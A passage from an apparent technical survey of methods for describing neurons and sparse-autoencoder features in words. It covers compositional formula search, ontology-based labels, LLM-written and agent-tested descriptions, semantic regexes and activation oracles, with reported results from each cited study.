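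Mu and Andreas then compared each neuron's IoU with the network's accuracy on the inputs where that neuron fired. The correlation was 0.31 for scenes, meaning the network did better when neurons with well-fitting formulas were active, but −0.60 for sentences. Objects and their parts are useful evidence of what kind of place an image shows, but individual words aren't enough to determine whether one sentence implies another, so a sentence neuron that fits a formula well is probably a shortcut. A high IoU shows only that the neuron matches the vocabulary, which may not suit the task.

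Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict how the networks would respond to altered inputs. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes to the prediction "swimming hole". When they coloured the water in such a picture blue, the network's prediction changed to "grotto", as did those of several other networks. Adding "nobody but" before "the ladies are cooking" made the sentence network wrongly predict "contradiction". These tests are stronger evidence than a high IoU on existing images because they check the formulas against new inputs. However, Mu and Andreas made the examples by hand, and some did not work on every network. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor led the original network, but not all the others, to predict "clean room".

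### Ranking images instead of comparing areas

IoU requires someone to outline each concept in each image. INVERT, introduced in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023), only requires labels saying which images contain each concept. It gives each image a single activation and searches for the formula with the highest AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image that satisfies the formula has a higher activation than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

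Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on the output neurons of image classifiers, where the correct label is known. Across three networks with 1,000 output neurons each, INVERT recovered 73% to 87% of the labels, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. They also point out that the small IoU scores in other work might be due to chance, and add a test of statistical significance. This test is too lenient if the same images were used to search for the formula, because the best of many candidates will score well partly by chance.

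A formula can also have a high AUC when many images that don't satisfy it activate the neuron as strongly as images that do. INVERT's most precise formula for one neuron was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. Only 150 of the 50,000 images satisfied it. On average, about 4% of the other images, or 2,000, activated the neuron at least as strongly as a given image of these vehicles. The formula may therefore describe only a small part of what activates the neuron.

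INVERT can require formulas to cover more images, but this lowers their precision. For the same neuron, "(public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car" covered five times as many images and had an AUC of 0.82.

### Covering the whole range of activations

All the results from Network Dissection and from Mu and Andreas's scene network concern the strongest 0.5% of activations. To include weaker activations, La Rosa and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to sort each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges, then searched for a separate formula of up to three concepts for each range. Five searches per neuron would have been slow, so they first estimated the highest IoU each candidate could reach and skipped those that could not be the best match. This reduced the average number of formulas scored in full per search from about 40,000 to 129.

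The average IoU was highest for the weakest activations, at 0.27, and lowest for the strongest, at 0.09. But the formulas for the weakest range were mostly combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey", which apply to parts of almost every image. La Rosa and colleagues found formulas of this kind in every range of an untrained network, so the high scores do not show that a neuron has learned anything. The scores are high because large areas overlap by chance. Two unrelated sets that each cover half of all pixels, for example, have an IoU of about 0.33.

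In the trained network, 93% of the weakest ranges and 37% of the next weakest had these default formulas, while the two strongest ranges had none. Between these extremes, the formulas often became more specific as activation rose. Weak activations tended to fall on general surroundings, such as buildings or sky, and strong ones on particular objects. One neuron responded to streets in more specific settings as its activation rose. Another had formulas about windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so a condition for it would have to include how strongly it fires.

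La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range, compared with Mu and Andreas's 31% for the strongest activations alone. The figures are not directly comparable, because a neuron with five formulas has more chances to include an unrelated concept. La Rosa and colleagues also caution that these judgements are subjective.

### Finding the best possible formula

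Beam search can miss the best formula. A neuron that fires only on red cars may have a low IoU with both "red" and "car", since most red things aren't cars and most cars aren't red. If neither concept is among the best at the first step, the search never combines them. It also cannot revise an earlier choice.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, present an algorithm that searches all formulas up to a given length without scoring each one. It calculates the highest and lowest IoU each partial formula could have, and discards the formula if its highest possible IoU is below one that another formula is certain to reach.

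In the water example, the neuron fires on 10 regions, and "water" has 6 hits and 6 misses. Suppose "river" has 4 hits and 2 misses, but we do not know how many of these regions are also labelled "water". If none of the hits overlap and both of the "river" misses do, "water OR river" has 10 hits and 6 misses, so its IoU is at most 10/16, or 0.63. If all the "river" hits overlap and none of the misses do, it has 6 hits and 8 misses, so its IoU is at least 6/18, or 0.33. The true value is 0.47. If another formula is already certain to score 0.65, the search can drop "water OR river" as a final answer without comparing any masks. The algorithm calculates similar limits for the formulas that could result from adding more concepts.

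The limits are exact for concepts that never overlap, so the search is fastest on datasets where each pixel has one label. On a dataset of street scenes with 25 non-overlapping concepts, it took less than a tenth of a second per neuron. On Broden, which has many overlapping concepts, it took about 96 minutes, roughly as long as Mu and Andreas's original beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that scoring every formula would take about 400 million hours.

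La Rosa and Gilpin used the exact answers to check how often beam search had failed to find the optimal formula. On Broden, with formulas of up to three concepts, it missed the optimal formula for 9% of neurons in one network, 23% in a second and 39% in a third. Most of the formulas it returned instead contained different concepts from the optimal ones.

The gain in fit was small. Where the two methods disagreed, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in the first network and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the third. The third network's scores are close to the minimum Bau and colleagues required to call a neuron a detector, so many of the corrected formulas still fit their neurons poorly. The results also show that formulas with nearly equal scores can have quite different meanings, so it is risky to draw strong conclusions from the highest-scoring one.

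In some cases, two formulas had exactly the same score. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". These disagree only about a ball pit in a dining room, and the dataset contains no such image. The two formulas are therefore true of the same images, just as Carnap's "horse" and "horse or unicorn" are true of the same animals. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second formula because it does not include an untested exception. No search over the same images could show which formula is right for the neuron, but a researcher could make a picture of a ball pit in a dining room and see whether the neuron fires.

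### Concept Induction

The methods described so far combine labels without using knowledge of how they are related. They treat "car OR truck OR motorcycle" as three unrelated labels, even though all three are motor vehicles. Concept Induction adds this knowledge from an ontology, a structured collection of classes and the relations between them. *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues) uses a Wikipedia-derived ontology with about two million classes.

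For each neuron, the method collects two sets of images. The positive set contains images that produce at least 80% of the neuron's highest activation, and the negative set contains images that produce at most 20%. Each image is represented only by a list of the objects people have labelled in it, linked to classes of the same name in the ontology. A program called ECII then looks for a class, or a combination of classes, that includes the positive images and excludes the negative ones. If a neuron responds to cars, trucks and motorcycles but not to bicycles or pedestrians, the program may return "motor vehicle", even if no image has that label.

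This is closer to an intensional definition than a chain of ORs, because it also applies to vehicles that appear in none of the images. It uses the negative examples directly, but it ignores where the objects are. If sinks, toilets and bathtubs usually appear together, the method gives little basis for deciding which of them the neuron responds to.

ECII scores an expression by the share of images it classifies correctly:

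coverage = (positive images included + negative images excluded) / (all images in P and N)

This score can be misleading when negative images greatly outnumber positive ones. With 20 positive and 580 negative images, a condition that is false of every image would score 580/600, or 0.97.

Dalal and colleagues therefore checked the labels on new images. They analysed 64 neurons in a network trained on ten types of scene, all with coverage scores of at least 0.88. They searched the web for pictures of each neuron's label and confirmed the label if at least 80% of the pictures activated the neuron. Thirty-two neurons met this standard. One neuron had a coverage score of 0.96 for "little bear, cabinet dresser" but responded to none of the pictures.

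Even when a label is confirmed, the neuron's firing is often far from sufficient to show that the label applies. The neuron labelled "crosswalk" responded to 81% of crosswalk pictures and 23% of others, a clear difference, but the neuron labelled "cars" responded to 97.5% of car pictures and 73% of others. On a second set of pictures, 29 of the 32 confirmed neurons had significantly higher activations for their own label. That test compares only how strongly a neuron fires, so a neuron can pass it and still fire on most other pictures.

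The labels also depend on the source of knowledge. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, Dalal and colleagues replaced the ontology with WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and confirmed labels for 31 of 53 neurons. Three neurons without confirmed labels got the description "stocks, framework" even though the dataset's business articles are about share prices. WordNet also defines "stocks" as a wooden frame for punishing people, and the method apparently used that sense.

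### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Every method in this section can only use concepts that someone has labelled, or that an ontology connects to those labels. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron that matches a concept missing from Broden will get a low score. Its label may also be misleading. In one of their examples, people said a neuron detected horizontal lines, but the method labelled it "crosswalk". The vertical-rails neuron was described in terms of cradles, buses and fire escapes because Broden has no label for vertical rails. This is the problem Otsuka described of choosing the columns, and searching the existing columns more thoroughly doesn't solve it.

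Changing the dataset can change the label completely. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled the same 123 neurons using two parts of Broden, and 60 of them got very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" using one set of images and "horse" using the other. The label from one set usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other, which suggests that these neurons don't simply respond to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to those in the network's training data.

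They also question whether networks use the labelled concepts at all. One explanation attributed the prediction "bathroom" to the presence of a toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. In their tests, each of these objects was harder for a network to learn than "bathroom" itself, so the network may not recognise bathrooms by first recognising the objects.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removed the need for people to outline concepts in images. The user lists concepts, a separate image model marks where each appears, and the usual search runs on those marks. For the strongest activations of a scene network, this gave an average IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 for human labels.

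The benefit was clearer for a network that classifies birds, whose training images had no suitable outlines. Labels from everyday scenes produced formulas that included unrelated concepts, "pool table" and "car". People rated formulas that used concepts chosen for the task 4.3 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 1.5 for those that used labels from everyday scenes.

Replacing the human outlines also changed the formulas. For the strongest activations of the scene network, the two versions agreed on only 56% of the labels. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same kind of object. Others were mistakes by the image model, which often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. In these cases, the error in the formula comes from the image model rather than the neuron.

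Users can also correct the vocabulary. One neuron's formula consisted of "trade name" and its synonyms, but the images that made it fire seemed to show shop windows, for which the dataset had no label. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the search included them in the formula and the IoU rose. A bad suggestion does little harm, because the search leaves out concepts that don't improve the fit. But someone has to think of the right concept first, which La Rosa and Gilpin did here by looking at the images.

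## Describing a feature from the examples that activate it

A model that writes free text does not need a list of concepts, as a formula search does. It receives the inputs that activate a feature and produces a phrase, which can name things that the datasets have no label for, such as splashes of water. But the phrase may not be the best fit for the feature, whereas an exhaustive search is guaranteed to find the best-fitting formula among those it searches.

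### MILAN

MILAN, the method from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, was the first to describe neurons in open-ended phrases. It starts from the fifteen images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions marked. To learn how people describe such sets, the researchers showed online workers those for about 20,000 neurons from seven image networks. Three people per neuron described what the regions had in common.

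The researchers trained two models on these 60,000 descriptions. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the exemplar set E with the phrase d. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all. Choosing the phrase with the highest p(d | E) would favour vague ones, because people often write something like "animals" whatever the details. MILAN instead looks for the phrase with the highest pointwise mutual information:

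pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d) = log [p(d | E) / p(d)]

The table applies this to the neuron that fires on grass near animals, with invented probabilities.

| Phrase d | p(d given E) | p(d) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 |
| grass near animals | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 200 |

"Animals" is the more probable phrase for these images, but people also use it for one neuron in twenty. They use "grass near animals" 200 times as often for these images as for neurons in general, so that phrase is chosen. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals p(E | d)/p(E), so the chosen phrase is the one that makes these images most probable. "Animals" makes them less probable because it also fits images of animals on sand or snow.

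In practice, MILAN multiplies log p(d) by 0.2, because the full penalty discourages common words such as "the" and produces ungrammatical phrases. This weakens the preference for specific descriptions. In the table, the specific phrase is 250 times rarer than "animals", which now gives it an advantage of only 250^0.2, or about 3. The specific phrase still scores higher, because "animals" is only 2.5 times as probable given the images, but it would score lower if its probability given the images were 0.02 instead of 0.04.

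The researchers compared MILAN's phrases with human descriptions of neurons in networks that were not used to train it. They scored the similarity with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts.

| Network and training data | Mu and Andreas's formulas | Network Dissection | Most probable phrase | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
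| ResNet, objects | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, scenes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Accounting for the base rate improved the score on every network, by 0.01 to 0.08. The formulas' very low scores are probably partly due to the measure, since a chain of ANDs and ORs looks nothing like a phrase a person would write.

The people who wrote the reference descriptions saw only the images that made each neuron fire. Agreement with them therefore shows that MILAN describes sets of images much as people do, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true of the neurons. The paper calls the comparison a sanity check. MILAN also made obvious mistakes. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, used vague phrases such as "similar color patterns", and missed the cupcakes when a neuron responded to both dog faces and cupcakes.

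### Language models as explainers

General-purpose language models can describe features without being trained on thousands of human descriptions. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. For each neuron, GPT-4 saw passages that activated the neuron, written as lists of tokens with their activations, and wrote a short description. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on text. The description's score measured how closely these predictions followed the real activations.

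Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI suggested that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, and that others respond to a single concept that people have no words for. The low scores were also partly due to GPT-4, which wrote worse descriptions than people did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the highest-scoring descriptions on other text and found that even these were often wrong.

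Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, applied the approach to SAE features. Their pipeline has three steps:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature fires.
2. Give an explainer model 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature fires, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed after each passage. The prompt requests one concise description of what the examples have in common and forbids lists of possible interpretations.
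3. Give the description to a scorer model, which has to decide which of a new set of passages activate the feature.

The last step is to treat the description as a condition and check it on new text. For the median feature, the scorer classified 74% of the passages correctly, compared with 51% when it was given a description of a different feature. Writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million features.

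A stronger explainer did not help much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions scored little better than those of Llama 3.1 70B, and both were about as good as a person's. Telling the explainer to reason step by step made no significant difference either.

The method also needs text in which the feature fires. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never fired on the 10 million tokens. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

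### Top examples, the full range and near misses

The explainer can only base its description on the examples it is given. One feature that Paulo and colleagues studied activates most strongly on the word "buffer". Given only the top examples, the explainer described the feature as representing something that separates or protects one thing from another. Examples from the whole range of activations included "buff" and "Buffy", and the explainer added these to its description. The scorer was right about 74% of passages with the first description and 93% with the second. Neither description states the simplest condition that the examples suggest, which is a word beginning with "buff".

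Including weakly activating examples can also hide a pattern. For another feature, the top examples led to a description about food, often leftovers, and the scorer was right 89% of the time. Examples from the whole activation range led to a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, and the scorer was right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

Sampling examples from the whole activation range gave better descriptions on average. Descriptions based on top examples were better at rejecting text on which the feature did not fire, but they missed more of the weaker activations. Many researchers now combine the two methods. For instance, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range.

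These examples all activate the feature, so they cannot show that a description is too broad. Similarly, the numbers 2, 4, 8 and 16 fit both "even" and "power of two", so they cannot show which description is right. *DECODE* (2026) also notes that activating examples do not test whether a description is specific to them.

Random text is a poor source of counterexamples. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a feature of the language model Qwen3-4B that had been described as responding to English negative contractions using "n't". Most random passages contain no such contraction, so they would not distinguish this description from a narrower one. When the researchers tested specific contractions, the feature responded only to "can't" and not to "won't" or "don't".

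Near misses like these must resemble the activating examples but narrowly fail to meet the condition. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* makes its scoring harder by using text that activates a different feature with a similar direction. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* instead searches for sentences similar to the activating ones and uses them to identify descriptions that are too broad.

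### Semantic regexes

An English description of a condition can be vague even when the explainer has seen the right examples. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) therefore had the explainer write in a small formal language. They modelled it on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, and chose its parts after looking through thousands of features.

| Part | Notation | What it matches |
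|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | any form of the word, such as "colors" or "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | any member of the category, such as "red" or "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Green" in "Green Party", but not in "green apple" |
| Sequence | `[:field color:][:symbol and:][:field color:]` | "black and white" |
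| Optional part | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose" and "a daisy" |

A vertical bar between two parts means that either will do.

One feature in GPT-2 fires on times followed by "p.m.". The explainer's English description was "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". To translate this, we can start with "p.m.", which is always the same string and so becomes a symbol. The times vary, so they become a field. The time comes first, which gives a sequence:

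`[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`

This matches "7:30 p.m." but not "7:30 a.m." or "half past seven in the evening". Replacing the symbol with `[:field part of the day:]` would also match "half past seven in the evening". Each part of the notation is therefore a separate claim that someone can test with an example that almost matches.

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two kinds of English description, one based on Bills and colleagues' prompt and the other on Paulo and colleagues'. GPT-4o mini wrote all three kinds for 100 features per layer from each of three SAE collections. The regexes were about as accurate as the English descriptions overall. On some measures, but not all, a statistical test confirmed they were at most 5% worse.

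The regexes were also shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for descriptions in the style of Paulo and colleagues and 55 in the style of Bills and colleagues. To measure consistency, the researchers had each method describe the same feature five times from different samples of its activating text. Two descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time for regexes, 12.2% for the Bills style and 0.0% for the Paulo style. Short strings in a restricted language are bound to coincide more often, and two different English sentences can mean the same thing. But exact matches are useful for finding duplicate features. For two features that both fire on "Advertisement", the regexes were identical while the English descriptions differed.

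The notation also lets researchers measure how complicated a description is by counting its parts. In all three SAE collections, features in later layers needed more parts, and more of these were fields.

Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to read a description of a feature, then write three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. Each answer's score was the feature's highest activation on the three phrases minus its activation on the near miss. Participants did as well or better with regexes for 9 of the 12 features. All the features had accurate descriptions in both forms, so the study compared how well people understood the descriptions.

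Extra detail in the English descriptions sometimes misled people. According to one description, the phrase "expected to" often indicates anticipation, so a participant wrongly assumed the feature would not fire on the phrase in a sentence without anticipation. At other times the regex left out too much. A feature for days of the week fires strongly only inside full sentences, but `[:field days of the week:]` led many participants to write a single word, such as "Monday". The English description prompted longer phrases, which worked better.

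The language has formal rules only for combining parts. Deciding whether something belongs to `[:field musician:]` still takes judgement, and the feature with that description fires on the names of famous musicians but apparently not on "guitarist". The notation also doesn't help with highly polysemantic features, whose regexes become long lists of unrelated alternatives.

### Descriptions from outputs and weights

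Activating text shows what triggers a feature, but not how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely. Together, these two facts suggest that the feature promotes expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

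The researchers describe outputs in two ways. A language model's last step multiplies an activation vector by a matrix, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The first method, VocabProj, applies this step directly to the feature vector w:

token scores = W · LayerNorm(w)

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector. The explainer then writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages while holding the feature at a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

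Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions against both the inputs and the outputs of a feature. For the input test, a language model wrote some sentences that fit the description and some that did not. The description passed if the sentences that fit activated the feature more. On neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on the top activating examples passed 86% of the time, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange.

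For the output test, a judge used a feature's description to pick out the text the model had written with that feature amplified. The other two sets of text were written with other features amplified, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. On one set of Gemma 2 features, the judge was right 49% of the time with descriptions from top examples, 57% with VocabProj and 55% with TokenChange. Combining both kinds of evidence beat any single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests for Gemma 2. The researchers also used output descriptions to come up with text to try on features that had never been seen to fire, and some of those features responded.

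*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes features from weights, without example text or an explainer. This is closer to Carnap's study of the robot's blueprint. An SAE feature has one direction for reading activations and another for writing to them. Comparing the reading direction with the model's input vector for each token gives a list of tokens likely to activate the feature. Applying the output matrix to the writing direction gives a list of tokens the feature promotes. One feature's output list includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "chilled" and "ice".

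Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if a few tokens stand out from the rest. By this definition, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B are semantic on the output side. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, which are the median values in one chosen layer, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. Requiring similar spellings also favours variants of one word over, say, a list of European capitals.

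The lists predict what the features do. Liu and Deng compared semantic features with comparable non-semantic ones. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, switching off the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than switching off the non-semantic feature did. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers had coherent output lists, but more than half did in the last layer. Input lists showed the opposite pattern, so using only input lists or only output lists would miss many features. Someone still has to describe what the tokens in each list have in common.

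### Agents that test and revise descriptions

In all these methods, the explainer writes its description once and gets no feedback on whether it was right. Bills and colleagues found that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on how the neuron responded to them. Agents, which are language models that can run experiments on their own, repeat this process several times. *SAGE* starts with four candidate descriptions based on ten top examples. For each description, the agent writes text that should activate the feature, measures the actual activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the description, or runs another test.

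One feature's existing description was about synchronization in multithreaded programs, especially locks. SAGE confirmed that the feature fires on locks in Python, C++ and Java code, and found that it does not fire on "He turned the lock on the door".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's descriptions with those on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their examples, using ten features from each of four layers in three models. On average, the share of newly written text that activated the feature as intended was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. Accuracy at predicting activations on existing text differed less, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. This pattern would be expected if SAGE's descriptions are often narrower, because text written to fit a narrow description will usually activate the feature, but the description may miss other text that does. SAGE's main test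 also fails to detect such omissions, because it accepts a description when text that fits it activates the feature.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that tests each candidate description of a feature by writing twelve prompts that should activate the feature and twelve similar ones that should not. One feature's first description concerned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. After revision, all the best descriptions mentioned that the text was informal French, which the first had missed. If quite different descriptions do equally well, the agent reports the feature as polysemantic.

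A revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence for revision than they appear, because the original description competed against up to four revisions. With four revisions, all as good as the original, one of them would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

DAFI, the agent presented by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, writes three descriptions of each feature: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are connected. The agent tests the input description with prompts that fit it and with near misses, and combines the results in a single score:

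input score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature, and R is the share of near misses that do not. A vague description with A = 1 and R = 0.5 scores only 0.67. On 100 features, DAFI's input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. Its output descriptions scored 66.7% on a separate measure, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. DAFI had an advantage in both comparisons because it revises its descriptions using the same scores that the researchers report.

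Liu and colleagues also found that the input and output descriptions had different meanings for 70.7% of the 215 features where DAFI described both well. One feature fires on text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", with no apparent connection between the two.

Agents do not always outperform one-pass pipelines. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent that could test hypotheses and amplify features, built because the one-pass pipeline of Paulo and colleagues sometimes produced false or unreadable descriptions. The agent's scores only matched the pipeline's, and human experts scored lower than both. The agent's revisions may have added little, or the scores may not have captured any improvement. *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, however, suggests that some features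 seem impossible to interpret only because earlier studies gave the explainer a single attempt.

Agents also use far more tokens than the one-pass pipeline. DAFI uses about 760,000 tokens per feature, so describing all 16,000 features of a small SAE would take about 12 billion. The 40 passages in the one-pass pipeline total only 1,280 tokens per feature, plus the prompt.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) trains the explainer on feedback from activations, which may give some of the benefit of repeated experiments without running them on every feature. Neuronpedia described one feature as web development instructions, but text written to fit that description did not activate the feature at all. The trained explainer correctly identified it as code in the programming language Dart. Another feature's existing description was third-person singular verbs, but the trained explainer found that the word "Hates"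 in film titles triggered it.

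## Translating the vector itself into words

An explainer model that works from examples can describe a feature only if someone has text on which the feature fires. Liu and Deng's token lists come from the weights, so they don't require such text, but a person still has to work out what the tokens have in common. Other methods give the vector itself to a model trained to turn vectors into text.

Researchers first tried this with word vectors, lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from the words that tend to occur near it. Herbelot and Vecchi (2015), in *Building a Shared World*, trained a model to convert a word's vector into a list of properties, each with a quantifier such as "all", "most" or "some". For "crow", the output might include "all crows are birds" and "some crows are tame". The first gives a necessary condition for being a crow, but the second doesn't help anyone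 decide what is a crow. Their method could only use properties from a fixed list. Noraset and colleagues (2017), in *Definition Modeling*, removed this restriction by training a network to write a dictionary definition from a word's vector.

Both methods learned from answers people had already written. No comparable set of human-written descriptions exists for feature vectors, so later methods differ mainly in where they get their training answers.

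### States and features

The vector to be described inside a language model may be an activation h, which is the model's state at one token of one text, or a feature vector w. These need different kinds of description. In the standard model of superposition, h is a weighted sum of feature directions, so describing h means stating which features are strongly present for one input. Describing w means stating for which inputs that one feature is strongly present.

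Suppose a network reads the number 8, and the features "even", "power of two" and "less than ten" are all active. A complete description of the network's state lists all three, but it covers only the number 8. If a researcher picks one of these features without knowing which it is, they can't use the description to predict whether it will fire on 6, but they can use a condition that specifies when that feature fires.

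Most methods that translate vectors were built for states. SAEVerbalizer, described below, was built for features.

### Patching a vector into a prompt

The simplest method needs no training. A researcher runs a language model on some text and copies the activation at one token. The researcher then gives the model a second prompt that asks for a description of a placeholder, and overwrites the placeholder's activation with the copied vector. The model's response serves as the description. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, work roughly this way.

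The model will write a plausible description whether or not it has used the vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites earlier evidence that familiar word associations can override the information in the vector. Its method, Concept Lens, therefore proposes a description and checks it in separate steps.

In one example, the model is given a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and should represent "black hole" internally before it outputs "event horizon". An existing tool shows that the activation favours the token "black". Concept Lens has the model extend "black" into candidate phrases, including "black hole". It then puts each candidate into a fixed prompt, records the resulting activations, and ranks the candidates by how closely these match the original activation.

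Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 sentences that refer to a concept only indirectly. Averaged over five models, the right concept ranked in the top ten for 36.6% or 54.5% of sentences, depending on which tool supplied the first tokens. With a method that uses a predefined list of concepts, the figure was 21.7%. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten at least 80% of the time. The method's main weakness is therefore that it often fails to propose the right phrase, much as a formula search fails when nobody has labelled the right concept.

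### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on three kinds of task for which correct answers are easy to get:

- **Questions about instructions.** The target model has been told to behave in some way, such as acting like a pirate. The oracle receives the activations and answers questions about the model's tendencies. Another model, which can read the instructions, supplies the correct answers.
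- **Yes-or-no questions.** These come from seven existing classification datasets. One question is whether the text expresses a positive sentiment.
- **Nearby text.** The oracle receives the activation at one token and has to write the text that came before or after it.

Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles could recover information trained into a model, such as biographical facts or harmful tendencies, even when the input text did not contain it. The oracles had never been trained on activations from such a model.

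*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and made up details when pressed. In one example from the forum version, the target model was working on a problem about arranging plates in a circle. The oracle correctly mentioned arrangements but then discussed the letters of "BANANA".

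Jakkli and colleagues also attribute many apparent successes to text inversion. Because so much of the training consists of predicting nearby text, an oracle can decode that text from the activation and answer from it, as anyone who had read the text could. The answer may be correct, but it reveals nothing about what the model has inferred from the text.

The question can also mislead the oracle by hinting at a plausible answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to prevent this by splitting the task between two models. The first turns the activation into text without access to the question, and the second answers the question from that text alone. This removes the hint, but it relies on the text reconstruction that Jakkli and colleagues consider a confound.

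In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data, the number of layers the oracle reads and the way it receives the vectors. They describe the gains in capability as marginal, though the oracles became noticeably easier to use. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in an activation and whether an oracle can put it into words, and finds that oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

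### SAEVerbalizer

SAEVerbalizer, published in August 2026, writes descriptions of SAE features. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, give a language model a fixed prompt and add a feature's direction to the activations at several of the prompt's tokens:

h′ = h + α · n · v

Here v is the feature's direction rescaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activations at those tokens, and α is the strength, normally 0.2. The researchers freeze the layers up to this point and train the later ones to describe the feature. After training, describing a new feature takes one short prompt and no example text.

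The descriptions used as correct answers in training come from Neuronpedia, where an explainer model wrote them from each feature's top examples. Meng and colleagues used a language model to keep only descriptions that were specific and well supported by examples with a coherent pattern. They tested the verbalizer on features it had not been trained on, and had another model judge whether its descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's. The table shows the agreement for layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The SAE's training prioritizes low-numbered features.

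| Training descriptions | Features meeting the training standard | Features meeting a stricter standard | Low-numbered features, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

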